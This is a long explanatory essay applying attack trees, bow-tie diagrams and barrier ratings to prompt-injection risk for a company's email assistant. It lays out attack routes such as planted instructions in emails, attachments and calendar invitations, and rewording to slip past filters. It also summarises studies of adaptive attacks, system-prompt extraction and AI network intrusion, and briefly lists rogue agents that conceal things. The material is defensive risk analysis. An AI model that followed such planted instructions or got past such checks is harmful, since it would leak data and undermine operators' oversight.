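  - Word the instruction so that the model follows it (*M*)

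A minimal attack set is a smallest combination of steps that succeeds, so the attack fails if the attacker drops any one of them. Safety engineers derive the equivalent sets from fault trees and call them minimal cut sets. The tree above amounts to this statement:

*(N or (P and L)) and (B or D) and M*

To find the sets, the analyst multiplies out the brackets as in school algebra, treating "or" as plus and "and" as times. This gives four combinations: *NBM*, *NDM*, *PLBM* and *PLDM*. In a larger tree, some combinations may contain a shorter one, and the analyst crosses these out because they include steps the attacker doesn't need.

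Suppose the company's filter from the original diagram checks the text of messages but not attachments. The company could also hold any email from an address it has never dealt with until an employee releases it. The table assumes that each barrier works perfectly on the step it covers.

| Minimal attack set | Filter on message text | Hold on new addresses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NBM*: new address, instruction in the message | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
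| *NDM*: new address, instruction in an attachment | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| *PLBM*: supplier's mailbox, instruction in the message | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| *PLDM*: supplier's mailbox, instruction in an attachment | Open | Open | Open |

Each barrier removes two of the four sets, and together they remove three. Neither is on the remaining route, although on the bow-tie the two bars would look like a double defence against the hostile email.

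The tree also shows which combinations of barriers would be enough. The company has to block at least one step in every set, and there are four ways to do this without blocking unnecessary steps: block *M* alone; *B* and *D*; *N* and *P*; or *N* and *L*. Blocking *M* looks like the best option because every set contains it. The standing rule against following instructions in email is meant to block *M*, and it would be enough if the model always obeyed it. The last two options depend partly on the supplier, who controls the password and the login code.

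An attack tree can also include the instruction split between an email and a web page, which a bow-tie cannot show. The analyst adds a branch that joins the two halves with AND. Blocking either half removes that branch, so the company could choose whichever is cheaper to block.

### Adding the defender's moves

An attack tree contains only the attacker's steps, so the barriers have to go in a separate table. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) puts attacks and defences in one tree, with attacks drawn as circles and defences as rectangles. Any node can have one countermeasure of the opposite type, which can have its own countermeasure, and so on for as many rounds as the analyst wants.

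The example is an attack on a server. An insider can use both an internal connection and a colleague's login, a thief can carry the server away, or an outsider can break in over the network. A firewall counters the outsider. To find out who wins, the analyst gives each basic action a 1 if it works and a 0 if it does not, then calculates up the tree. An attack with a countermeasure succeeds only if the attack works and the countermeasure does not. If every action in the example works, including the firewall, the outsider's branch is 0, but the other two are 1, so the attacker wins.

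On the email tree, suppose the company adds a scan of attachments to its filter. The filter reduces *B* to 0 and the scan reduces *D* to 0, so the assistant never reads a planted instruction and the company wins. The attacker then writes the instruction in a language that the filter does not cover. If *F* is the filter and *R* is the rewriting, the step now works when

*B and not (F and not R)*

When all three are 1, the inner bracket is 0 and the step returns to 1, so the attacker succeeds again. The company could respond by translating every message before filtering it, which reduces *R* to 0 and makes the filter effective again.

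A bow-tie can show the same exchange, with the rewriting as an escalation factor on the filter and the translation as a control on that factor. A bow-tie normally stops there, while an attack-defence tree can continue to the attacker's response to the translation. For most teams, one or two rounds are probably enough, since each further round covers a more specific trick that the attacker may never use.

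The calculation treats every move as either working or failing completely. A filter that catches nine in ten hostile emails has to be counted as working or failing, even though an attacker can send the same email to fifty employees. Kordy and colleagues can also attach costs, times and probabilities to the steps, but they warn that questions about these are easily too vague to answer. "What are the costs?" could refer to the attacker's costs or the defender's, and to the lowest or the average. The attacker's lowest cost is that of the cheapest open route, which is usually more useful to a defender than an average that includes routes nobody would choose.

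### Catalogues of known attacks

The company won the second round only because the tree included no other way for text to reach the assistant. If the assistant also reads calendar invitations, an outsider can put the instruction in one and bypass both the filter and the scan. A brainstorming group may miss such branches, so analysts also consult catalogues of known attacks for ideas.

#### ATLAS and ATT&CK

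The largest catalogue for AI is ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage of the attack. EC-Council, a security training body, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies of attacks on real systems. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for November 2025, a total of 140.

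An analyst can go through the tactics in order and ask how somebody might achieve each one against the email assistant. The answers become new leaves on the attack tree, or new lines on the bow-tie if they need different barriers. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describe the lowest grade, "feasible", as a technique that has worked in a research setting. The next grade is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real attacks. The grades help shorten a long list, but a team that keeps only the realized techniques will miss those that attackers have not yet used.

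The steps involving the supplier's password and login code don't involve AI, so an analyst would look for them in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and now covers some AI-related attacks. It also lists 182 groups of attackers, so it can help the analyst specify both the actor and the action in Potter's sentence.

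#### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a much shorter list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the ten entries in December 2025, and that edition is still the one on OWASP's website (OWASP, 2025). Not all ten belong on the left edge of a bow-tie. The last column of the table shows where each would go on the email assistant's diagram.

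| Entry | What happens | Place on the bow-tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | The central event itself |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Consequence, such as deleted records |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its remit | Makes several consequences worse |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Somebody poisons a component that the agent loads | Threat: the tampered software tool |
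| 5. Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run hostile code | Consequence, if the assistant can run code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text stays in memory and alters later behaviour | Threat, possibly with a long delay |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Threat, if other agents write to the assistant |
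| 8. Cascading failures | False signals spread through automated systems | Consequence, often on a higher-level diagram |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades somebody to approve a harmful action | Escalation factor on the employee's approval |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own | A different central event, which needs no attacker |

Only three of the ten are threats on this diagram, but the others are still useful for finding gaps in it. The ninth, for instance, adds an escalation factor missing from the original diagram. An employee might approve a message because the assistant gave a good reason for it, not just because he was tired of clicking.

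Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", and they name an incident for six of the ten, but none for leaked credentials, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust. EchoLeak, the incident for goal hijacking, is close to the email example because hidden prompts made a workplace assistant leak data. The entries also overlap. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the list, traces many of the risks to agents that can treat untrusted content as an instruction, so one barrier against prompt injection could count towards several entries.

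NIST's draft taxonomy will probably become another standard prompt list for identifying attacks. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The agency is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the categories may still change.

#### Searching from the system outwards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system rather than from past attacks. Their taxonomy has four broad categories: what the system can do, what it knows, its affordances, and the parts of society it could harm. Affordances are the inputs, connections and surroundings through which the system interacts with the world, including unintended access points. Each category divides further, down to individual hazards at the fifth level.

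For the email assistant, affordances are the most productive category. An assessor who lists every input will find calendar invitations even if nobody has attacked through one before. The list would probably also include file names, email signatures and error messages from other programs.

The assessor then takes one item at a time and imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach, while everything else stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Suppose the assistant may now write to any outside address without approval, but is otherwise unchanged. A planted instruction that used to produce an approval request on an employee's screen would now cause a leak. The assessor can therefore identify this change in permissions as dangerous before the company makes it.

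This kind of search is broad but shallow. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The search finds accidents as well as attacks, and analysts still have to work out the steps of each attack. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest taking those steps from catalogues, for example by turning ATT&CK's entry on phishing into a hazard in which an AI system writes a convincing message for each victim.

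### Attacks that nobody has listed

A catalogue such as ATLAS can help a team find attacks it has overlooked, but not attacks that only the attacker knows. With accidents, such a gap matters only by bad luck, because corrosion is no likelier to start in a pipe that the engineers left off the diagram. An attacker, however, gains by looking for what the defenders left out. When a technique enters ATLAS, some companies add a barrier against it, which makes unlisted techniques more valuable to attackers.

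Catalogues also reflect where researchers have looked. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review for the British government by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, found 22 studies on risks in collecting and preparing data but only 7 on risks in distributing and maintaining a finished system. Those later risks include tampering with a software tool after it is installed. The review collected 23 case studies, some only proofs of concept, and warned that real cases were scarce. Known cases are scarcer still because some victims keep quiet and some attacks go unnoticed.

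The growth of ATLAS gives a rough idea of how quickly a list of attacks goes out of date. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 in November, so a team that finished its diagram in between would have missed 18 entries within weeks. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because some new entries describe attacks that had existed for a while, and others split up an old entry or cover kinds of agent that the team does not use. The count also does not measure how many attacks are still missing from ATLAS.

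#### Whether a list could ever be complete

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of rules can stop every adversarial prompt (text that gets an AI system to break its operator's policy). In part of the argument, an attacker takes any prompt that the policy should block and puts a harmless request about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this." The policy should also block this longer prompt. The attacker can repeat this without end, so a list of forbidden prompts will never be complete.

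Vassilev's main theorem adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. The theorem does not prove that some prompt will always get through, although NIST, where Vassilev works, presents it that way. The statement he shows to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a filter does not need to know that length to judge whether the prompt is harmful. A filter could also stop every adversarial prompt by blocking all prompts, though this would make the assistant unusable.

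His practical conclusion is still sound because language is ambiguous. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", one of his examples, could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. A filter that has only the text must treat all three alike, so if it is lenient enough for the historian, it will sometimes help the thief.

The argument is about individual prompts, however, whereas a bow-tie lists threats, and a single threat such as "hostile email" covers an unlimited number of prompts. An outsider can reach the assistant only through something it reads, a change to its software or model, or a person who has access to it. A team can check a list of threats at this level against the assistant's inputs and permissions, and can reasonably hope to finish. This would show that every route has a line on the diagram, but not that the barriers on that line can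 stop new attacks. Similarly, the taxonomy by Wisakanto and colleagues is meant to give full coverage at its upper three levels, while the hazards at the bottom are only illustrations.

#### Narrowing the gap

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, tests the details that broad classes leave out. A successful attack proves that a route exists and usually shows which barrier failed, but a failure proves much less, because the testers may have missed the attack. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore treat red-team results as a lower bound on what can go wrong. Red teams also tend to start from the same catalogues as everybody else. They should spend some of their time on inputs that no catalogue mentions, because a patient attacker would look there.

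Regular revision keeps the list current with public knowledge, and the catalogues now make this easier. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that MITRE has begun writing rapid reports on major incidents. Revision can only shorten the time between an attack's first known use and its appearance on a company's diagram, so it does not help the first victims.

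Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming and updates to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This is a more realistic goal than completeness, although cheaper AI agents could lower the cost of finding attacks for both attackers and red teams. He also recommends limiting the damage when an attack gets through. A bow-tie is well suited to this because its reactive barriers do not depend on how the central event came about. If an instruction arrives through a route nobody thought of, such as a calendar invitation, the assistant still needs an employee's approval before it can send the customer list to an outside address. An unlisted threat is most dangerous when it avoids the central event, as a bribed clerk does, because it then avoids those barriers too.

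Potter expected a threat model to last a year or two, reasoning that threats change slowly with economics and politics. That may still be true of the actors and their motives, but the steps in the attack tree change much faster. A team should review those steps about once a month and whenever the assistant gains a new input, tool or permission. Potter also advises teams to move rejected threats to another document and never delete them. The team should record why it rejected each one. If it rejected a threat because only a nation state could carry it out, it will then know to return that threat to the diagram once a criminal group can do the same with an AI agent.

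## Barriers against an attacker who adapts

Once every threat has its own line on the diagram, the team has to decide what counts as a barrier, and teams often count too many things. CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 preventive barriers and 32 reactive ones. They warn that managers who see so many barriers may come to believe an accident cannot happen. Under the stricter rule that CCPS and EI recommend, a threat line usually has one to five barriers.

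### The tests for a valid barrier

Every barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. This rule was written with valves, walls and alarms in mind, but a company can also apply it to the controls on its email assistant.

A preventive barrier is effective if it can stop the threat completely on its own. For CCPS and the Energy Institute, a reactive barrier only has to reduce the harm. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) adds that a barrier has to be "big enough", "strong enough" and "fast enough". Unless it works just by being there, as a wall does, it also needs a way to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A pressure sensor is therefore only part of a barrier, which could be completed by a controller and a valve. By this test, Binance's alarm on large transfers was also only part of a barrier.

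Barriers on the same line are independent only if no single fault can disable two of them. CCPS and EI also require each barrier to be independent of the threat. In a chemical plant this is usually easy to check. For instance, a fire alarm does not meet this condition if the fire would burn through its cable. Independence from the threat is probably the hardest condition to meet against a deliberate attack, because the attacker can write his email with the filter in mind.

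Finally, a barrier is auditable if someone can check that it performs as expected (Fiorentini and Marmo, *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety*, 2018). The table applies the three tests to four of the assistant's controls.

| Control | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Only against emails that it recognises as hostile | Separate from the assistant's model, but the attacker chooses the wording it judges | Yes, with test emails |
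| Model trained to resist planted instructions | Only when the model does resist | No: it shares the model with the standing rule | Partly: the company can test the behaviour but not inspect the training |
| Tool permissions | Yes, for the actions they forbid | Yes, if ordinary software enforces them outside the model | Yes, by trying each forbidden action |
| Employee's approval | Only if the employee understands the request | No, if he relies on the assistant's own explanation | Yes, with a log and occasional test requests |

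Tool permissions work best against an attacker who adapts. They determine which tools the assistant may use and on what, and they belong on the right of the diagram because they take effect after the assistant has accepted a planted instruction. If the assistant can open files but not delete them, no email can make it delete the records. But permissions can't protect the customer list this way, because the company wants the assistant to read customer files and send messages.

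The employee's approval covers that gap, and the company can easily make it more independent. The mail software should show the employee the recipient's address and the attachments directly, so that he doesn't depend on the assistant's description of them.

Manton and colleagues rank barriers by type. Barriers that work simply by being there are usually the strongest, followed by automatic ones and then those that depend on people. This order suits accidents better than attacks. An automatic filter is not subject to fatigue, but an attacker who can buy the same product can practise against it thousands of times in private. The attacker cannot practise on an employee in the same way, because the employee may mention repeated strange requests to a colleague.

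### Activities that only support a barrier

Companies also tend to put training courses, audits and maintenance programmes on their diagrams. CCPS and EI object that these influence many barriers but are not barriers themselves. Fiorentini and Marmo reject "audit" as a barrier because it leaves open what anyone does after the audit, and "fire and gas detection" because it leaves open who decides and what happens next.

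For the email assistant, a staff course on prompt injection supports the employee's approval, and an annual red-team exercise supports the filter. Both can go on side branches, as controls on escalation factors. If the company drew them on the main line as well, the diagram would show two more barriers against the hostile email than there are.

The boundary between barriers and support is not always clear. Fiorentini and Marmo count inspections and maintenance as possible human barriers in one passage and as support in another. A practical test is whether a measure would act on a hostile email that arrived this minute. The filter would, while the course at most affects how well an employee does their part.

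When CCPS and EI exclude training as a barrier, they mean courses for operators. A developer's training of a model is similar in one respect, since it took place months before the hostile email arrived. The barrier is the behaviour that the training produced, so it should be labelled "the model ignores planted instructions" on the diagram, with the training listed as support. The standing rule against following instructions in email supports the same behaviour in the same model, so the training and the rule together count as one barrier at most.

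### When the barrier becomes the target

Barriers also fail without an attacker. At Buncefield, a British fuel depot that exploded in 2005, maintenance staff had taken a tank's overfill switch out of service a few months earlier and had not put it back correctly. A bow-tie would show this maintenance error as an escalation factor on the switch. Nobody was waiting for that switch to fail, but someone attacking an AI system may wait for a filter to go down for maintenance or try to bring it down himself.

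Escalation factors can represent an attack on a barrier well when that attack is a separate act, such as wearing out the employee who approves messages or stealing an administrator's password to turn off the filter. The company could control the password attack by requiring a second administrator to agree to any change. The team only has to remember to look for deliberate acts, which the handbook's definition ("a situation, condition, defect, or error") does not mention.

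Some escalation factors help an attacker who did nothing to cause them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to identify web pages that contained planted instructions. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, also flagged about one harmless page in seven. A company whose filter blocked that much legitimate material would probably loosen it or turn it off. Two small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained for the task flagged only 1 to 7 per cent of harmless pages, so the choice of detector can serve as a control on this factor.

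The notation works much less well when a single act both carries the threat and attacks the barrier. According to Manton and colleagues, an escalation factor can only stop a barrier from working and can't cause the central event. But an email worded to get past the filter is itself the threat, and its wording defeats the barrier. Manton and colleagues also want each escalation factor to be more specific than "the barrier fails". "The attacker finds a wording that the filter misses" is hardly more specific, and the only obvious control on it is a better filter.

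It makes more sense to treat this as a limit on the barrier's strength and record it in the barrier's rating. But the rating then depends on who tried to defeat the barrier and how hard they tried.

### How much the tester matters

Safety engineers often rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. They can estimate this for a valve by testing many valves of the same kind. The closest equivalent for prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Definitions vary between studies, so readers have to check them before comparing figures.

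#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. The original tests mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. The retests used adaptive attackers, who observe how a defence responds and change their next attempt accordingly. Some were programs, and the others were more than 500 people in an online competition.

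Several of the defences resemble the email assistant's. Two of them, like the standing rule, use the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Against these two, fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of the test scenarios and adaptive attacks in more than 95 per cent. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters in more than 90 per cent of scenarios, and past the fourth in 71 per cent.

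These attackers had a great deal of computing power, and the program that attacked the filters had access to each filter's confidence in its verdict. An outsider who emails an insurer doesn't see that score unless he has obtained the same filter and practises on his own copy. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all, and did not measure how much effort a real attacker would need. Inside knowledge made a difference against one defence that relies on a hidden check. Attacks succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95 per cent when he knew its design.

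They still think filters are worth having, because a filter is easy to install and stops some unsophisticated attacks. A filter can therefore be a reasonable barrier against a beginner with copied prompts but a poor one against a well-equipped criminal group.

#### Sixty-four attempts against seven agents

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that browse the web, starting from instructions that someone had planted on real websites. They gave each of seven agents 1,024 tasks. If the original instruction failed, an AI system used the agent's response to revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. A task counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

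The original instructions succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 30.66 to 95.41 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate after revision, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.23 per cent. Attacks on both succeeded much less often when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file, than when he only wanted a false answer. The rates for changes were 7.90 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 28.52 per cent for GPT-5.5. This is somewhat reassuring for the email assistant, whose worst consequences involve actions, but attacks of this kind still succeeded on 59 to 91 per cent of tasks against the other five agents.

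The comparison changes two things, since the attacker can revise his text and also gets 64 attempts instead of one. Even if every attempt on GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49 per cent chance of success, at least one of 64 would succeed on only about 27 per cent of tasks, so repetition can't explain the whole rise to 65 per cent. The figures don't separate the two effects for Sonnet 5, whose rate started higher than GPT-5.5's and ended lower. The experiment also leaves out the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which Chen and colleagues tested as a detector but not under adaptive attack.

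Another of their results is directly relevant to the first test for a barrier. They asked models to classify pages, and separately had the same models carry out a task on those pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had identified the instruction as an attack when asked to classify the page. A company should therefore not accept a good detection score as evidence that its assistant will resist attacks.

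#### A swarm of attacking agents

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the most resistant model in any of these experiments. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested it with 100 invented scenarios in which a model used software tools on a user's behalf. The attacker tried to make the model use an unrelated tool in a harmless way, for example to record somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario in teams, shared notes, and had 320 attempts between them.

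When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacking model, it resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66 per cent over the full budget. Against three weaker Gemini models, it resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 attempts. Attacks reused from a public contest among human attackers succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models. A company could honestly describe Gemini 4 Argon as almost perfectly resistant or as failing in a third of scenarios, depending on which test it quoted.

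The experiment was harder on the model than normal use because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model and deliberately chose harmless goals, so the model's general caution about doing harm could not help it. A harmful request, such as one to send out a customer list, might well have met more resistance. When one of the weaker attackers could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, resistance fell from 100 to 92 per cent.

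### An output filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found a barrier that does hold. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a model's standing instructions. An adaptive attacker then tried to extract them in rounds of ten attacks, for up to 500 rounds. The study compared nine setups, including one with no defence. An output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the secret instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied only on the model to protect itself leaked nearly everything within 300 rounds.

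An attack would gain almost nothing for many rounds, then extract nearly everything in a single round. One defence, which placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions, leaked only a fragment in its first 25 rounds but broke in round 277. A tester who stopped after 250 rounds would have given this barrier a high rating.

The filter's perfect record is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program detected leaks by the same kind of text matching that the filter used to block them. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it, so the experiment could hardly have recorded any leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss disguised leaks. The total number of attacks is also unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Most of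 the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

### What distinguishes the barriers that hold

The reasons Deep and colleagues give for the filter's success are more convincing than their count. The filter is separate from the model, so it does not matter what the attacker has persuaded the model to do. The filter always gives the same verdict on the same response. It also compares the response with a short list of known secrets, whereas an input filter has to recognise every possible wording of an attack.

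All three advantages are real, but they did not solve the problem of disguise. A thief can decode a stolen password, so he loses nothing if it leaves the company in encoded form. He can't disguise his email address this way, because a message must carry the real address to reach him. Suppose the company's mail software lets the assistant write only to approved addresses. The attacker can word his instruction however he likes, but the software will still check the address he wants the customer list sent to. A barrier is most likely to hold if it checks something that the attacker can't change and still get what he wants.

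None of these studies tested a list of approved addresses, so this conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment. It is consistent with the view of Kurakin and colleagues that defences should probably not depend on hardening the model alone. An approved list does not stop an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox. An insurer's assistant also has to be able to answer new customers, so an employee would still need to approve messages to new addresses.

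Weaker barriers can still be useful together. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted part of a secret, and none extracted a complete one. Each of those defences had leaked nearly everything when used alone. An input filter and a well-trained model are therefore worth keeping on the email assistant's diagram, as long as nobody rates them as able to stop a determined attacker on their own.

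### Why ratings expire

CCPS and EI distinguish a barrier's inherent strength from its condition. Inherent strength is how effective the barrier is when everything is as the designer intended, and condition is its current state. In a chemical plant, strength stays much the same while condition declines through wear and missed maintenance, so inspectors concentrate on condition. A barrier against attackers can be in perfect condition and still become less effective as attackers improve.

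The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has seen this happen quickly. It tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one. AISI states that its networks at that stage had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

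The institute then built a harder one, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review and contained no planted way in. Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that the institute expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did. The results came out on 1 December.

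| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the oldest of the three) | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The figures for the two older models come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also describes conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not measure how likely the public version of the model is to break into a real company with staff on duty.

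It does show how quickly a rating can go out of date. A company that had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have rated it very highly, and that rating would have been badly wrong for the next model, even though the network had not changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

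To gauge the pace of progress, the institute also estimates the longest security task that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that pace. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year.

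This trend is about breaking into computers, and prompt injection may not follow it exactly. But when Kurakin and colleagues compared five attacking models, the best at prompt injection, Gemini 4 Argon, also scored by far the highest on a separate test of exploiting software flaws.

CCPS and EI suggest that a plant review its barriers in rotation, so that the team examines every one in depth over about 12 months. That is too slow for a filter against planted instructions. Their review list starts with a more useful question, which is whether the demands on the barriers have changed, including through new threats. A new attacking model is such a change, even if it comes out the day after a review.

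### What to record for each barrier

Manton and colleagues recommend that a team record each barrier's type, owner, strength and current condition, and that the owner be one named role. The strength of a barrier against attackers means little unless readers know how it was tested, so the entry should also state the attacker assumed, the number of attempts allowed, the date of the test and the events that should prompt a new test. The table gives an example for the email assistant's input filter, with invented results.

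| Item | Entry for the input filter |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of IT security |
| Attacker assumed | An outsider with a leading public AI model and his own copy of the filter, but no access to the company's systems |
| Attempts allowed | 150 per scenario, each revised in the light of the last |
| What counts as a success | The planted instruction reaches the assistant at least once |
| Result | 38 successes in 100 scenarios |
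| Test date | 2 December 2026 |
| Retest trigger | A clearly stronger public model; a published attack on this type of filter; a change to the filter; a new input for the assistant; any real attack that gets through |

The team should test with as many attempts as the attacker could make before somebody noticed. Five may be reasonable if the security team investigates any sender after five blocked emails and the attacker cannot practise in private first. If the attacker can practise in private, five is far too low, and the company should test with as many attempts as its resources allow and state the number next to the result.

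CCPS and EI suggest showing a barrier's condition by colour, with green for effective, yellow for partially effective, red for not effective and white for no data. A barrier should turn white when its retest trigger occurs. For example, if a stronger model comes out, the filter should turn white that day and stay white until somebody retests it, even if it was green before and has worked without a fault since.

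## Whether several barriers fail together

A rating describes one barrier, but a hostile email usually has to get past several. If three barriers stand on its line and each misses 10 per cent of attacks, the usual way to find the combined rate is to multiply:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent*

Out of 1,000 hostile emails, the first barrier misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses one. Three mediocre barriers together seem to stop as many attacks as one excellent barrier, which explains much of the appeal of layered defence.

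The calculation is right only if the barriers fail independently. The second barrier misses 10 per cent of all hostile emails, but here it receives only the 100 that got past the first. If whatever got an email past the first barrier also makes it harder for the second to stop, more than 10 will get past both. Anyone who estimates the chance of losing control of an AI system by multiplying the failure rates of its safeguards also assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

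### One shared weakness

Suppose that 2 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness that all three barriers share, such as a language that none of them handles well. Each barrier still misses 10 per cent overall, so separate tests would give the same three ratings as before. The combined result is very different:

1. Of 1,000 attacks, 20 exploit the shared weakness, and all 20 get past every barrier.
2. Each barrier misses 100 attacks in total. Apart from those 20, it therefore misses 80 of the remaining 980, or about 8.16 per cent.
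3. If the barriers are independent for the remaining 980, the number that pass all three is 980 × 0.0816³, or about 0.53.
4. The total is 20.53 attacks in 1,000, or about 2.05 per cent.

That is about twenty times as many as multiplying the miss rates predicts, and nearly all of them get through because of the shared weakness. A fourth barrier with the same miss rate and the same weakness would only reduce the total from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. A much worse barrier, which misses half of all attacks but does not share the weakness, would reduce it to 1.03 per cent.

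The 2 per cent also reflects only how attackers behave now. An adaptive attacker who discovers the weakness will use it every time, and all his emails will get through.

When several barriers fail for one shared reason, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a failure also requires a coupling mechanism, which exposes all the components to the same cause (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*). In the example, the cause is the unfamiliar language, and the coupling mechanism might be that the developers trained all three barriers on similar text. The nuclear industry has studied the problem longest, with guidance going back to 1975 according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, assesses a fault at a plant, it still finds that the potential for common-cause failure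 often accounts for much of the risk.

#### Shared difficulty

Barriers can also fail together without any common flaw, because some attacks are hard for every barrier to catch. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to catch and half are hard, and each of three barriers misses 2 per cent of the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones. Each barrier then misses 10 per cent of attacks on average, and multiplying the three averages predicts that 0.1 per cent of attacks will pass all three. Even if the barriers are independent within each half, the actual figure is about 0.29 per cent, nearly three times the prediction.

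Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who worked it out for software in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, although engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

For two barriers, the correct rule adds one term to the multiplication:

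*chance that both fail = (chance that A fails × chance that B fails) + covariance*

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. Researchers often rescale it into a correlation called phi, which is 1 if two barriers fail on exactly the same attacks. In the example with the shared weakness, any two barriers both fail on 2.65 per cent of attacks, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives 1 per cent. The covariance is the difference, 1.65 percentage points, and phi is 0.18. Most people would call that correlation weak, but in this example twenty times as many attacks get past three barriers as would if the failures were independent.

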